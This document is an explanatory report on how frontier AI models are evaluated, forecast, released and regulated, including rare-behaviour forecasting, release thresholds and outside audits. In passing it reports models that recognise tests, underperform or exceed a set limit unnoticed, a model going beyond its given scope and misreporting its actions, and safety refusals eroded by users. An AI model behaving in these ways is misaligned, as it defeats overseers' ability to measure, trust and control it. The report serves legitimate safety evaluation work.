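Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that variation to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt in a sample, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. For a specific output, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Otherwise, they estimate it by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

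They then convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises as p does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maximums, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the riskiest prompts in the sample. To predict the riskiest of n future prompts, they find the score at which S(ψ) equals 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

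Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose p is one in a million for a set of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for a set of 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 6/4, or 1.5.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | How the evaluator knows |
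|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the evaluator had sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, she would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. From the forecast, she learns that after a million prompts, somebody will probably have found one that works about once in 15 tries.

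Jones and colleagues successfully forecast model behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. These behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. Such forecasts are much more useful than a report of zero failures in a small sample, which gives only an upper bound on the average failure rate.

The forecast depends on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones. Real users may ask about different things, and an attacker who improves a prompt after every refusal isn't drawing prompts at random. The method also can't predict a failure with an entirely separate cause. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that switches off a model's refusals. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and the model's responses to the other prompts may show no sign of the phrase.

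Small errors in the fitted line also grow as the forecast extends further beyond the data. In the example, a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 would lower the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 3.5%, and a factor of 1.6 would raise it to about 11%. Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of responses to one prompt, so an outside tester who can't see the model's token probabilities may have no data in the part of the tail that matters. The forecast will also be wrong, even with perfect measurements, if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

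### Checkpoints, subskills and staged release

Developers can reduce the chance of a surprise by testing checkpoints during training. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a checkpoint does much better than forecast, the developer can pause training.

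A checkpoint from pretraining may not yet follow instructions or use tools, so testers have to train it briefly on the task before they can treat a failure as good evidence that it lacks the capability. They also need to test later checkpoints, because the o3 and GPT-4o results show that a model can become much more capable with almost no change in loss. If checkpoints are too far apart, the whole rise from 1% to 36% in the 20-step example could happen between two of them. Even tests of frequent checkpoints leave out the tools, budgets and teams that people will combine with the finished model.

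Tests of subskills can fill some of that gap. Evaluators split a dangerous task into steps, start the model from a correct position at each one, and estimate how close it is to completing them all. Multiplying the success rates assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, which may not be true. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, notices half of its failures, and gets one more try with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes

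0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 88%,

and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from about 1% to about 8%. The calculation can also be too pessimistic about safety, because a model that does well from a correct starting position may lose track of a long task on its own. Subskill tests don't measure that kind of planning, and they leave out any route to the harm that the experts didn't think of.

Staged release tests the effect of many users. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in steps, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November, while watching for misuse. A developer can also give a single model to a small group first. If 2,000 early users have 50 conversations each, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about ten times. But if the developer's monitoring catches only a fifth of cases, the developer has a 14% chance of noticing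 none. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing at all.

Early users are also a poor sample of later ones if the developer has vetted them, because vetting is meant to keep attackers out. Their conversations can make a forecast's prompts more realistic, but they can't show what a determined attacker will try. A staged release also works only while the developer can still withdraw access. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't recall the copies and usually can't see how people use them.

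## Deciding on release from the results

A developer has to decide about release with incomplete evidence, and often with a launch date close. If it decides what the scores mean only after seeing them, it can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a high one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a method adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then ties each warning sign to a protection. For example, once a model solves 20% of a set of hidden hacking tasks, the safeguards might have to stop 99% of a red team's attacks. If they can't, the company pauses.

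Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and most companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause. Some companies may be more careful in practice than their frameworks suggest, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has loosened a limit it never stated.

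### Margin and expiry

A threshold needs a margin because every measurement has an error and because models keep improving after the test. If ability doubles every d months, the best models t months after a test are ahead of the tested one by a factor of

2^(t/d).

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the growth of time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table compares that rate with the two slower rates from METR's own data.

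| Age of the result | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

At the fastest growth rate, a result two months old understates the frontier by a factor of about 1.5, and one six months old by about 3.2. The post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, so it makes sense to calculate the margin at more than one rate.

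Suppose a developer must have extra safeguards ready by the time its models reach a 40-hour horizon, and needs six months to build and test them. If horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months, it should start when a model reaches 40/3.2, or about 12.5 hours. If it waits until a model reaches 40 hours, the safeguards will be six months late.

The same arithmetic gives a result an expiry date. If T is the threshold and U the upper end of the tested model's confidence interval, the developer's next models could reach the threshold after about

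d × log₂(T/U) months.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was about 12 hours, so a 40-hour threshold gives 3.6 × log₂(40/12), or just over six months. Starting from the best estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes would give more than ten months, but that ignores the chance that the model was already more capable than the best estimate.

Even six months was too long for a result to stay valid. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that the upper end of METR's interval for its time horizon reached 66 hours. Some of that jump came from a less precise measurement, but the best estimate also rose to about 12 hours, when the trend would have predicted 9.5 at most. A result therefore expires on its expiry date or when a new model comes out, whichever is earlier.

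These factors describe successive models. The doubling time compares the best models at two dates, while a released model's weights normally don't change. A single model can still become more dangerous after release if people build better scaffolds for it or can afford longer runs, but these gains don't follow the same curve. In AISI's hacking tests, a 20-fold larger token budget lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, more than the trend gives in six months, and an attacker can buy that budget on the day of release. If the testers had already used good tools and a large budget, later gains may be small. How fast a model's score was still rising when the testers stopped is a better guide to the margin for that model.

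### Models that change after release

Using test results to decide on release assumes that users get the model that was tested. Developers update their models in separate steps, so they can test each new version before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change continuously as people use them. A chatbot that remembers a user's name by looking up a note is different, because its weights stay the same.

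The initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses requests, mostly for honest reasons, so it learns to give in. After six months, its capability score and refusal rate are no longer accurate, even though no one has attacked the model. Its refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite that behavior.

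Constant retesting would help, but the model might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The initiative suggests drift bounds, which limit how far a model may change from the tested version before it must be tested again. It also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Setting a drift bound would require a measure of distance that tracks dangerous ability, and no mature one exists. In January 2026, the initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not yet reached frontier models and was probably some way off.

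### What developers did when tests stopped ruling danger out

Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests for this had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. At first, 11 people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it.

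Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

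A bigger problem was that the survey's lowest answer, "unlikely", meant any chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

METR also found that the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out" the threshold, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed to danger. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had only summaries of those conversations. METR doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its own experiments with software developers. Staff estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6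 at anywhere from 30% to 700%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without such outside evidence. The evidence from public use could not have supported Anthropic's decision to release the model, because it came after the release.

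The survey question may also have used the wrong threshold. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing any researcher completely, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction.

Developers released other models with added safeguards once they could no longer claim the models lacked dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic with Mythos 5.1. The case for release then depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, after the Hugging Face break-in showed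 that sealed environments alone could not contain its best models.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope it had been given and the other of whether it reported what it had done.

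Both tests measure behaviour, and a model may pass only because it recognises the test, so a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. OpenAI could therefore use the results to stop a release, even though better results would not have shown that the model was safe. It also had a comparison with the model already in use, which is easier to interpret than a score alone. To judge how well the process worked, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI set its threshold for release before it saw the results.

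*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. If the choice is left to the company, it can also release a model on its own judgement.

### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers could judge a model independently if they had enough time and access. In July 2026, some told Axios that developers were giving them days with a new model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits, so they couldn't finish large tests before release. The UK's AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6.

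Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, also questioned the timing, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before release. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

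METR's most thorough look inside a company was not tied to a release. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) report that METR held about 15 interviews and saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received direct access to those models.

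METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR measured 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

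Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern when companies are racing each other. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered, but the public has to trust its judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

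Brinsa reports that in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who read only the public version, which omitted the central estimate, could have assumed that the speedup was well below two.

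In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier would have roughly doubled between those two dates. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

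The terms of access are slowly becoming more formal. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. By the autumn, it could only redact. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such rules matter even for careful evaluators. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

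### What the law requires

Most of the current rules govern a developer's written plans and reports, and leave the design of its tests to the developer.

| Rule | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act; signatories give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, which also covers models used only inside the company |
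| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |
| US federal framework | Developers voluntarily give the government early access to their top models |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an adaptive test, because it calls for open-ended testing in signatories' evaluations. The main duties under the three state laws don't include held-out or adaptive tests. A developer whose own framework relies on static benchmarks could meet those duties and still have weak evidence about its model.

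California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to run a particular hidden test by a particular date than a promise to run "appropriate" evaluations. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless regulators also specify what a framework must contain.

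US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). Secret questions could work as a held-out test, but the framework is voluntary.

### Four positions on what to do

**Static benchmarks are best used for screening and comparison.** They are quick and inexpensive to run, and every model gets the same questions. A developer with ten small models can use them to find the two that need expert attention, and RAND's biology results show that some old questions still separate new models. But according to The Next Web, David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Harder questions can fix that for a while. A more lasting problem is that models scoring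 below the cut-off for further testing are not examined closely, so any ability the benchmark misses stays hidden. Developers can reduce this danger by setting the cut-off far below the capability threshold, but they will then have to examine many harmless models.

Adaptive and realistic tests find abilities that fixed questions miss, and they can give an upper bound on a model's abilities when they include tasks it fails despite serious effort. But they are slow to build. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy, and at the fastest rate in the table, the frontier grows by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. GPT-6 Astra and its successor then beat the range in every completed run. There are good reasons to spend more on such tests, since those runs showed AISI that the models were dangerous, and regular testing doesn't have to wait for each release. But to clear a model, testers need a task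 the model fails despite serious effort, and they may not have one in time.

If capability is this hard to bound, **a developer can rely on safeguards and outside audits**, assuming that the model is dangerous and concentrating on controlling it. The developer then doesn't have to prove that an ability is absent, and auditors can inspect the company's practices as well as its model's scores. But safeguards need testing too, and the same statistics apply. If a red team fails in 59 independent attacks, the true success rate could still be 5%, and an attacker who tried 20 times at that rate would have a 64% chance of getting through. The developer also has to know roughly what the model can do to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and auditors see only what the company shows them. This approach works best for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

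One position is that no capability test can certify safety. Testers see only what they manage to draw out of a model, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, so some doubt remains even when a model fails many tests. This position is hardest to refute for the most capable models, which may recognise tests and have abilities that nobody thought to look for. Its practical weakness is that somebody still has to decide whether to release each model, and a developer that dismisses test results will fall back on something like the Opus 4.6 survey. The doubt is also much smaller for a weak model that fails easy tasks even after further training.

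Some people who accept the fourth position would limit capability directly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit would spare developers from having to prove that each stronger model was safe. But enforcing it would require measuring a model's capability, and a model that scored below its true capability could exceed the limit unnoticed.
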